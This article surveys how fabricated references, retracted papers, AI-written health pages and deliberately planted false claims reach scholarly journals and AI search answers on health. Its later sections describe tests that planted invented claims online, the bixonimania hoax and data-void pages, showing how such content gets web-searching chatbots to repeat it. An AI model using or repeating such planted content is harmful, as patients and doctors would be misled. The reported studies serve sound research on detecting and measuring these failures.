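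Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 during 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Roughly 9% of the references that the software classed as fabricated were probably real. The problem was more common in review articles, which summarise a field for doctors, than in other papers. In one 2025 paper on techniques for urinary diversion, 18 of the 30 references checked were made up. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and was credited to real urologists.

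*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found far more non-existent references than the Lancet audit. The team searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. In August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. At about 51 references per paper, that is about 14 non-existent references per 100 papers, compared with the Lancet audit's figure of about 0.5 per 100 papers for the end of 2025.

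Most of the gap probably comes from what each audit could check. Topaz and colleagues left out references without an identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter their audit only with a made-up identifier or one belonging to another paper. The larger estimate could be too high if authors now cite more real sources that the databases don't cover. It could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, and an invented reference can spread from paper to paper. The true figure is probably much closer to 14 than to a half.

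Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Fake references can also come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, or from authors who invent them. But the timing fits AI use, and in the part of the data that Zhao and colleagues checked for AI wording, papers with more of it also had more non-existent references. They found little sign that a few wholly fake papers caused the increase. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.02 points. Authors typically seem to have accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking them all up.

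Choosing higher-impact journals would remove little of the problem. The rate was lowest in the tenth of journals with the highest scientific impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no consistent pattern in between. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and estimated that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the published versions after peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

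Software that checks references could help, though current tools raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had already checked by hand. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

A claim with a made-up reference may still be true, but its author never read the cited evidence, and readers cannot use the reference to check the claim. Searching for the title is also becoming a less reliable way to detect these references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, for publications that do not exist and are listed only because other papers cite them. A person or AI tool that searches for one of these titles will therefore find it listed. Counts of non-existent papers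 also miss a subtler error, in which a real reference does not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common, but no one has a reliable way to count it across millions of papers.

### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

A journal can retract a paper it finds to be fraudulent or badly wrong by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Retraction would also be the main way to withdraw a paper that AI had invented. The studies below test whether retractions reach AI systems at all, though most of the papers they cover predate ChatGPT.

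Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 papers from Retraction Watch's database of retracted research: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. In five questions per paper, they asked for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles on that topic, and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

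| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic answers without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of these tools rely on fixed databases that their makers do not regularly update with new retractions. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The second column is more worrying, because a doctor who asks about a topic has no reason to ask about retractions. With only 15 papers, the differences between individual tools mean little, and the companies have since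 replaced most of these models.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) tested three chatbots more narrowly, asking each one question about the content of each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek did so once. DeepSeek's low number may reflect difficulty identifying the source papers rather than any knowledge of retractions, since ChatGPT was the best of the three at identifying them.

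Language models seem to learn poorly from their training data which papers have been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a great deal of public attention. The models had no web access, but every paper had been retracted at least nine months before their training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models still answered that the paper had not been retracted, often on the grounds that the title and abstract mentioned no retraction. Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, its explanation of why was usually wrong.

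Thelwall found that the opposite mistake was rare, with 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers on full articles still in good standing. So the models had learned something about which papers were retracted, but not enough to protect users. As the first section explained, corrections on the web can in principle reach a search tool within weeks. For retracted papers, this helps only if the tool checks each paper's current status before using it, and the results from 2025 suggest that most tools did not.

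### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no peer review, but volunteers can delete a bad article within hours. Developers have trained language models on its text since the earliest ones. In an early study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to each flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, then ran them on new articles. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. False alarms would account for at most about one percentage point of the English figure. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted a business or a point of view. The study covers all subjects and gives no separate rate for medical entries. New articles are also a small part of Wikipedia, whose pages on common diseases are many years old.

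On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia tightened its rules by adopting a guideline under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited" (quoted in 404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*), so it would not have stopped an editor from pasting a chatbot's paragraph into the existing article on diabetes. Editors may still ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided that it adds no content and they review the result. The other exception is for translating whole articles (Boing Boing, 2026, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*).

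A month earlier, German Wikipedia went further, voting 208 to 108 to ban text that a language model had created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). Because editions have different rules, an AI-written passage that one edition tolerates could enter another through a permitted translation, unless the translator checks the sources.

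Enforcement depends largely on people noticing AI-written text. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, saw more and more text with the marks of AI writing in those editors' articles during the first half of 2025, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Its staff checked whether the cited sources existed. In January 2026 it warned editors against pasting in chatbot text, because the cited sources often did not support it. An editor who only confirms that a reference exists would miss this error, as the large audits of journals do.

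These rules do not apply to encyclopedias that are designed to be written by AI. The best known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with articles generated by its own model, Grok. Its authorship is undisputed, so an AI-text detector would add little, and the important question is whether each medical entry is accurate.

Since September 2026, the visual editor on English Wikipedia has warned users who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning should catch careless users, but someone who retypes the text or first pastes it into a plain text file will probably never see it.

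## What AI search tools cite when asked about health

Researchers who want to know whether AI search tools use AI-written health pages have to audit the tools from outside. They put a set of questions to a tool, save the answers and collect every page the answers cite. Some auditors then classify the pages by running an AI-text detector over them. Others classify them by publisher, such as a hospital, a government agency or a clinic with something to sell.

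An audit's results depend heavily on which questions it uses. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions but for only 9.5% of the rest. Timing matters too, because companies change these tools often. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), AI answered 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. Most audits cover a few days or weeks, so their figures go out of date quickly.

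### Pages that a language model wrote

The earlier estimate that about 16% of cited sources were AI-generated comes from 712 queries that Allaham and Diakopoulos put to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of these, 257 were about health. They came from a public collection of questions that people had asked AI search tools in spring 2025. One person asked whether children should have their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak, and another asked whether an anti-nausea drug and a laxative can be taken together.

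A program entered each query through the tools' ordinary web pages, so the researchers would see what a user sees. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 73% of them and ran Pangram's commercial detector on it.

Health had the highest share of flagged pages, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics. The differences between tools were much larger. The counts for health work out as follows:

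| Tool | Health pages cited | Flagged as AI-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,072 | 655 | 31.6% |
| Gemini | 1,744 | 316 | 18.1% |
| Perplexity | 1,972 | 237 | 12.0% |
| ChatGPT | 3,121 | 200 | 6.4% |

These shares are too low because the totals include PDFs, videos and dead links that the detector did not process. If health pages were readable as often as other pages, the detector flagged around a fifth of the readable ones.

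The detector probably also missed some AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested it on 200 human-written texts and 200 new AI-written ones, and it classified all 400 correctly. But it classed as human 33 of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had exposed as AI-generated. If it misses AI-written pages at that rate generally, the true share across all three subjects is nearer 23% than 16%. However, nobody has confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written. Another detector, GPTZero, classed almost as many of them as human, though not always the same ones.

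Most of the flagged pages came from sites that the tools rarely cited. Two-thirds of the 1,754 sites with any flagged page had exactly one. At a few sites, though, the detector flagged every cited page, including all 41 from biologyinsights.com and all 13 from medshun.com. Copilot's health answers cited 33 of the Biology Insights pages.

The flagged share was far lower at established sites, at 4% of the 1,078 cited pages from PubMed Central and 1.3% of those from Wikipedia. Even so, PubMed Central was the largest source of flagged health pages in Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers. Some of the flagged journal articles may only have been edited with AI, but readers get no help in telling which. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages and found no statement that the publisher had used AI.

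A larger audit, Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, covered only Google. The company Originality.ai took 29,000 queries on health, finance, law and politics from a collection of real Bing searches, then ran its own detector on the pages that AI Overviews cited. The detector flagged 10.4% of the citations as AI-generated and classed 74.4% as human-written. It could not classify the other 15.2%, mostly because the page had too little text or the link was broken. Without those, the flagged share is 12.3%. The company gives no separate figure for health.

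Lambert also compared the citations with Google's ordinary results for the same query. Just over half of the cited pages were outside the top 100 results, well beyond where a person would normally scroll. The detector flagged 12.8% of these pages as AI-written, compared with 7.7% of the cited pages inside the top 100. Lambert is director of marketing and sales at Originality.ai, which sells the detector and benefits if people worry about AI text, though its estimate is lower than the one from Allaham and Diakopoulos.

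Google has objected to counts of AI-generated content in general. After Graphite published one in October 2025, a Google spokesperson said it is hard to say definitively whether something is AI-generated because people use AI in their work to so many different degrees, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Figures from Ahrefs support the objection. The company ran its detector on 500,000 pages cited by AI Overviews and found some AI text on 87.8% of them, but classed only 3.6% as purely AI (Bernstein, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more than human ones*). The result can look alarming or reassuring depending on which figure is quoted. The objection is much weaker for a site like Biology Insights, where the detector flagged every page.

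Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* found almost no correlation (0.017) between a page's share of AI text and its position in the list of citations. The analysis covered only pages that an AI Overview had cited, so it can't show whether AI text helps a page get cited.

Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and by Perplexity were AI-generated, well below the half of new articles that Graphite classes as mostly AI-written. But the tools also cite old articles, so the gap doesn't show that they avoid AI text.

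### Who publishes the health pages

Whether a page comes from a national health service or a vitamin shop may matter more to a patient than whether AI wrote it, and an AI-text detector can't identify the publisher. Google has long applied stricter standards to health pages in its ordinary search rankings, so several teams have checked whether AI Overviews cite the same pages.

In *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record Google's US results for 900 health queries. They report an "AI prevalence" of 87.7%, which measures how often AI answers appeared, not how many sources were AI-written. The sources of the AI answers overlapped with the ordinary results by only 46.2%. Clinical authorities did well in the ordinary results, while the AI answers gave more room to videos from users, and YouTube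 was the second most cited source.

In Germany, YouTube was the most cited source. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) analysed 465,823 citations that the search-marketing company SE Ranking collected by running 50,807 health queries from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube received 4.43% of the citations, followed by NDR, a public broadcaster, with 3.04%, and the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, with 2.08%. In the ordinary search results for the same queries, YouTube ranked 11th.

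YouTube's lead is less worrying than it sounds, because more than 95% of the citations went to other sites, and hospitals as well as influencers can post videos on YouTube. Hospitals, clinics and other medical channels posted 24 of the 25 videos that the overviews cited most often. But those 25 make up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and Deda did not check the rest.

Deda also reports that almost two-thirds of the citations went to sites without strong medical safeguards. That figure depends heavily on how SE Ranking sorted the sites. It listed more reliable types, including hospitals, insurers, pharmacies and government bodies, and counted everything else as less reliable. The list has no category for public broadcasters, so NDR was presumably grouped with commercial blogs. The combined share for government institutions and academic journals, about 1% of the citations, is more informative.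 SE Ranking sells software that tracks how often AI answers mention a brand, so it has an interest in showing that those answers differ from ordinary search.

ChatGPT appears to rely more on official sources. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), medical institutions made up 30.6% of 615 cited health sources, government resources 19.3% and commercial health platforms 12.4%. The difference from Germany may come from the country, the questions or the categories as much as from the tool. In the same study, 64.7% of the sources had no named author, and 41% were undated or from before 2020. When a page lacks an author or a date, readers have little information to help them judge whether a person wrote it or whether its advice is current.

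In the most recent and most detailed audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI built for testing AI models. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. Overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average but included only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. They favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results leaned towards hospitals and government services.

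Agnoli and colleagues scored both sets of pages on six signs of credibility, such as whether a page discloses its funding. The pages the overviews cited did worse on four signs and no better on the other two. The gaps were small, and the largest was in whether a page had a qualified author or the backing of a recognised institution.

Studies of searches on all subjects disagree about whether AI search cites more or less credible sources than ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* found that AI search surfaced significantly more low-credibility sources, while Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because the studies measured credibility differently. They gave each website a numerical score, whereas the earlier work sorted websites into broad classes that can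 put a careful newspaper and a partisan one together. For health questions, the small disadvantage that Agnoli and colleagues found is the better guide, because they examined individual pages, which neither of these approaches does.

### Clinics that sell the treatment

Averages over thousands of health questions can hide subjects where sellers dominate the citations, such as stem-cell treatment. Clinics in many countries sell unproven stem-cell therapies for conditions that have no cure, often to parents of disabled children.

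A team led by Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, including whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's. The team ran 540 queries across London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the answers contained 5,025 links. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), for-profit businesses selling treatments supplied 23.4% of the links, research institutions 49.1%, and government and other public institutions only 3.7%.

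The share of links that went to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. All six got the same questions, so a high share is avoidable even with what the web contains on this subject. The companies' choices about search and ranking evidently make a large difference.

About a sixth of the commercial links (17.3%) led to clinics that do not offer stem cells. They offer applied behaviour analysis, a contested therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. The study counted sellers and did not count how many pages were AI-written. An answer can also link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven, so the link counts do not measure how often the chatbots repeated the clinics'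 claims.

### The Guardian's investigation

In early January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation in which medical charities and health experts reviewed Google's AI Overviews. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. Deda recounts that one overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was wrong and could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another gave misleading information about liver blood tests that could make people with serious liver disease believe they were healthy. Google replied that many of the examples lacked context and that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate and link to reputable sources.

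On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two searches, for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and of "liver function tests". Two days later the news site Gizmodo confirmed that neither search produced an overview any more. But slightly reworded versions of the questions could still bring one up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google does not comment on individual removals. It said that its own clinicians assess disputed cases, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*.

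The Guardian's reporter, Gregory, later concluded in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google gives too little prominence to the warning that its medical advice may be wrong.

These errors could have come from bad pages or from poor summaries of good ones, and the difference matters for the loop. The liver answers look more like poor summaries. The Guardian said they offered "masses of numbers, little context" and took no account of a patient's sex or ethnicity. A hospital's page can correctly list its own laboratory's ranges, but an overview that presents them as normal for everyone will still mislead people. The cancer advice is harder to explain. Doctors often recommend less fat to people with gallstones, so the model may have applied sound advice about one illness to another, but this is a guess. The same mistake could also have appeared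 first on an AI-written page.

### Whether the answers follow their sources

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the particular patient and decision. The liver answers seem to have failed on adequacy. Two of the audits above tested on a large scale whether cited sources supported the claims.

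Xu and colleagues broke their AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited page conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%. Claims that cited credible websites were about as likely to lack support as others, so replacing weak sources with better ones would not fix this problem.

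Health answers did much worse in the Agnoli audit. Agnoli and colleagues used a program called HallOumi to check whether cited pages supported the statements, and it rated 47.1% of the statements it could score as supported. But the program was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it rated 54 as supported, while human readers rated 67 as supported. After correcting for this, the researchers put the supported share at 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another fifth of everything in the overviews was factual statements with no citation.

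An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The two audits' results probably differ partly because trending searches tend to be simpler than HealthBench questions, which average 44 words. The teams also used different AI models to check the claims.

Google disputes the use of AI for such checks. An earlier test of 4,326 searches, which also used HallOumi, rated AI Overviews 85% accurate with one version of Google's Gemini model and 91% with the next. A Google spokesperson replied that the test "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark", according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The complaint is fair, and the human sample in the Agnoli audit addresses only part of it. Those human readers, whose judgement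 doesn't depend on HallOumi, found no support for a third of the statements.

To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues used the marking schemes that doctors wrote for each HealthBench question. A language model did the marking, and in a check it agreed with doctors slightly better than doctors agreed with one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost most of the accuracy points for omissions rather than false statements. The doctors wrote the schemes with longer chatbot answers in mind, which puts short overviews at a disadvantage.

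AI search tools often leave medical safeguards out of their answers to health questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Agnoli and colleagues describe an audit on the same subjects in which the vast majority of AI Overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

For 2,065 of the answered questions, the doctors had named at least one specific wrong or harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made at least one of these claims in 22.2% of cases. Overviews did better on emergencies, giving suitably urgent advice to seek care in 94.9% of 413 cases.

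In the audit, overviews whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate or complete than those whose statements did not (a correlation of 0.01). The 320 overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Higher scores on one of the two credibility checklists were associated with slightly better answers, and higher scores on the other with slightly worse ones.

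Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The cited pages may be outdated or contradict medical consensus, in which case following them closely would not help. The model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and then look for pages to cite. The audit can't establish which of these apply. HallOumi's mistakes would also make any real relation look smaller, and a weak one appeared among short, single questions (0.06).

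The second and third explanations would change how to interpret every count of citations to AI-written pages. If the model answers from its training and adds links that did not inform the answer, an AI-written page among those links does little damage to that answer. The page could still damage later answers, more slowly, as part of the next model's training corpus.

### When an AI-written source makes an answer worse

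Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* describes a tool repeating an invention from AI-written pages, though the case doesn't involve health. In September 2025 the search consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field, and it described a Google update that had never happened. Both of its citations were AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. No reliable page could have contradicted the posts directly, since nobody reports on an update that doesn't exist. The same would be true of an invented treatment or side effect.

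No audit described here measures how often this happens with health questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos identified the AI-written pages but did not grade the answers, and Agnoli and colleagues graded the answers but did not look for AI-written pages. Finding poor sources and poor answers together also does not show that the sources caused the errors. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Microsoft's Copilot cited many unverified websites about dietary supplements, and only 179 of its 540 answers agreed with the evidence. The errors may have come from those websites or from the same popular beliefs in Copilot's training data.

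Agnoli and colleagues have published their data, so someone could run a detector on the cited pages and compare the scores of answers with and without AI-written sources. But obscure questions may have both more AI-written pages and worse answers, because little good material exists on them, and this could confound the comparison. A cleaner test would ask the same tool the same question with and without the AI-written page available. Outsiders can't remove someone else's page from Google's index, but they can publish a new one and see whether the answers change.

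## Tests that planted false health claims online

Some researchers have published web pages containing health claims they made up, to see where the claims reappear. If a made-up disease appears in a chatbot's answer, the answer must trace back to the planted pages, because nobody else has written about it. An audit can't trace ordinary health claims with that certainty, because many pages make the same ones.

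The reasoning fails if the question reveals the claim. When asked about a disease whose name was absent from its training data and retrieved sources, a model may still describe a plausible illness. An answer counts as a trace of the planted pages only if it includes a detail that only those pages could have supplied, such as an invented cause or statistic.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease to show her students how text on the web reaches language models, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly gives people pink eyelids and sore eyes after too much blue light from screens. She chose a name that any doctor should find absurd, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

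Her team published the first of two blog posts on Medium in March 2024. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org. The site received the first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May.

The authors do not exist, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims 92% accuracy in spotting the disease, which it calls impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy and credits a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons. The second paper describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and sorts them into skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from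 I to VI.

All the open admissions are in the body of the papers. The abstracts read as almost entirely serious. One says that the disease affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people, and the other reports a randomised trial with a highly significant result. If a search tool passed only the abstracts to its model, the model would not have received the admissions.

Chatbots soon began describing the disease as real. Nature reported the story in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays the answers Nature collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The newsletter aicentral reports that Perplexity also presented the disease as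 real within months.

Gemini's answer is better evidence than Copilot's that a chatbot had found the planted pages. Copilot's sentence would fit almost any unfamiliar disease, so Copilot could have written it without finding them. Gemini's answer contains the cause that the team had invented. But some of the questions asked about eyelid discolouration from blue light, and if Gemini was answering one of those, it could have taken the detail from the question.

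Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing only the symptoms, so that the chatbot had to supply the name. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then screens and blue light, and named bixonimania only after ruling out the other conditions. This is the strongest trace of the planted material, since the name existed nowhere else. However, she described these exchanges informally and did not report how often the name came up.

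### Search or training?

The models' April 2024 answers about the disease probably came from search, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the test with Common Crawl in mind and expected the disease to reach them through their training data. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April and the second was not online at all that month, so the answers must have drawn on the blog posts and perhaps the first preprint. A developer is unlikely to have collected those pages, trained a model on them and released it in under seven weeks.

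The blog posts alone may have been enough. Osmanovic Thunström had thought a few mentions would have no effect, and had expected some filter to keep the preprints out. She told Scientific American that the systems picked up both the posts and the preprints.

It is harder to tell where later answers came from. QOSHE's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* (2026), a copy of an Upworthy article from April 2026, says she has screenshots in which Copilot and Gemini still describe bixonimania as a recently proposed or described condition. By then, models trained after spring 2024 could have learned the word in training, but the preprints had stayed online for almost two years, so a search tool could also have found them for each answer. Testing the same models with web search off, as Thelwall did for retracted papers, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

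That test is no longer possible for newer models. After Nature's article, several AI systems began to correct their answers, and the web now has many accounts of the hoax. A chatbot that calls bixonimania fictional today may be drawing on those accounts, so its answer is poor evidence that it has become better at spotting fabrications.

### The Cureus paper

The disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, the Springer Nature journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a passage on screen time, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra wrote: "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles.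 They cited the second hoax preprint, whose full title, given in their reference list, ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and says the editors no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision.

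Nobody has established how the authors found the preprint. A chatbot may have suggested it, or it may have turned up in an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles. Either way, they or their reviewers could have discovered the hoax by reading the preprint. Software that checks journals for non-existent references would probably not have flagged this one, because the preprint existed.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because the claim now appeared in a journal article. This is plausible but untested. The chatbots had begun repeating the claim seven months before the Cureus paper came out, and no one compared their answers before and after it. The paper shows that a claim can pass from a preprint into a journal that AI developers and search tools treat as a better source. Anyone who checked a chatbot's answer during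 those sixteen months could have found what looked like independent confirmation.

### Fifty-six more invented claims

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October 2026 as *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 claims about health, business, law, politics and technology and posted one web page about each. Every claim concerned a "data void", a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information.

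The design avoids several weaknesses of the bixonimania test. Before publishing, the team used ChatGPT to check that little or nothing was available on each subject. Every page contained invented names, phrases or facts, so the team could recognise its content in an answer even without a link. The team reported every answer, including those in which the planted page did not appear.

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They collected the answers 25 days after the pages went online, too soon for training to have affected them. The tools used or listed the planted page in 156 answers, or 31%. In 144 of these, the tool used the content and linked to the page, in five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources.

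The researchers then looked for warnings in the 149 answers that had used the content, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. Only 40 (26.8%) had one. Adding up the results for the three tools gives these figures:

| Tone of the question | Answers in which the planted page appeared | Answers using its content that carried a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (33.9%) | 14 of 55 (25.5%) |
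| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31.0%) | 8 of 50 (16.0%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28.0%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) |

Sceptical users were almost as likely as other users to get the planted content, and the small difference could be due to chance. They were more likely to get a warning with it, but most still got none. The choice of tool made no clear difference either.

Guerra and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 write the pages from their outlines, and ChatGPT-5.2 was also one of the tools they tested. The planted page appeared in 50 of its 168 answers, so text the model had written was in its own answers less than a month after going onto the public web.

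Health claims appeared about as often as claims on other subjects. Their odds of appearing were 0.85 times the average across subjects, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.23. The test showed no sign that the tools were much less likely to include health claims, but with only 56 claims in five fields, it could have missed a moderate difference.

The site that hosted a page mattered far more than the page's subject. None of the 15 least visible pages appeared in any answer, and excluding them raises the overall rate to 42.3%. Much of the AI-written health text on obscure sites may therefore never reach a search tool's answers, even if web crawls contain a lot of it.

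In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's citations, pages with a summary near the top were more likely to be cited once ChatGPT had retrieved them. Guerra and colleagues speculate that models may process only a small stretch of text from the start of each page. If so, that could explain how the jokes in the bixonimania papers went unnoticed.

### Claims with and without competition

Guerra and colleagues chose subjects with almost no other sources and did not test how the same claims would do against good sources, so the 31% does not estimate how often ordinary AI-written health pages influence answers. The clinic page on low testosterone from the first section, for example, would have to compete with pages from hospitals, medical societies and many other clinics.

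Osmanovic Thunström's symptom questions hint that planted pages have less influence when they compete with text about real conditions. The planted pages were the only material available when she asked about bixonimania by name. But when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot could draw on a great deal of text about real eye conditions, and it mentioned the invented one last.

Real medicine also has data voids, such as newly marketed supplements and very rare diseases, and the planted-claim tests are most informative about these. In those tests, people were trying to get a falsehood into the answers, or at least to see whether it would appear there. Nobody deliberately spreads an ordinary chatbot error, but a clinic that repeats one may still promote the page to attract patients.

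### The same falsehood in a hospital note

The bixonimania preprints had abstracts, tables and references, and this scientific appearance may have made models more likely to accept their claims. In The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) examined how the form of a text affects whether models accept false medical claims. They put the misinformation directly into prompts rather than planting it on the web, which isolates the step after a tool has retrieved a document.

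HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The team used conversations from forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, gives smaller totals of nine leading models and more than a million prompts in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*

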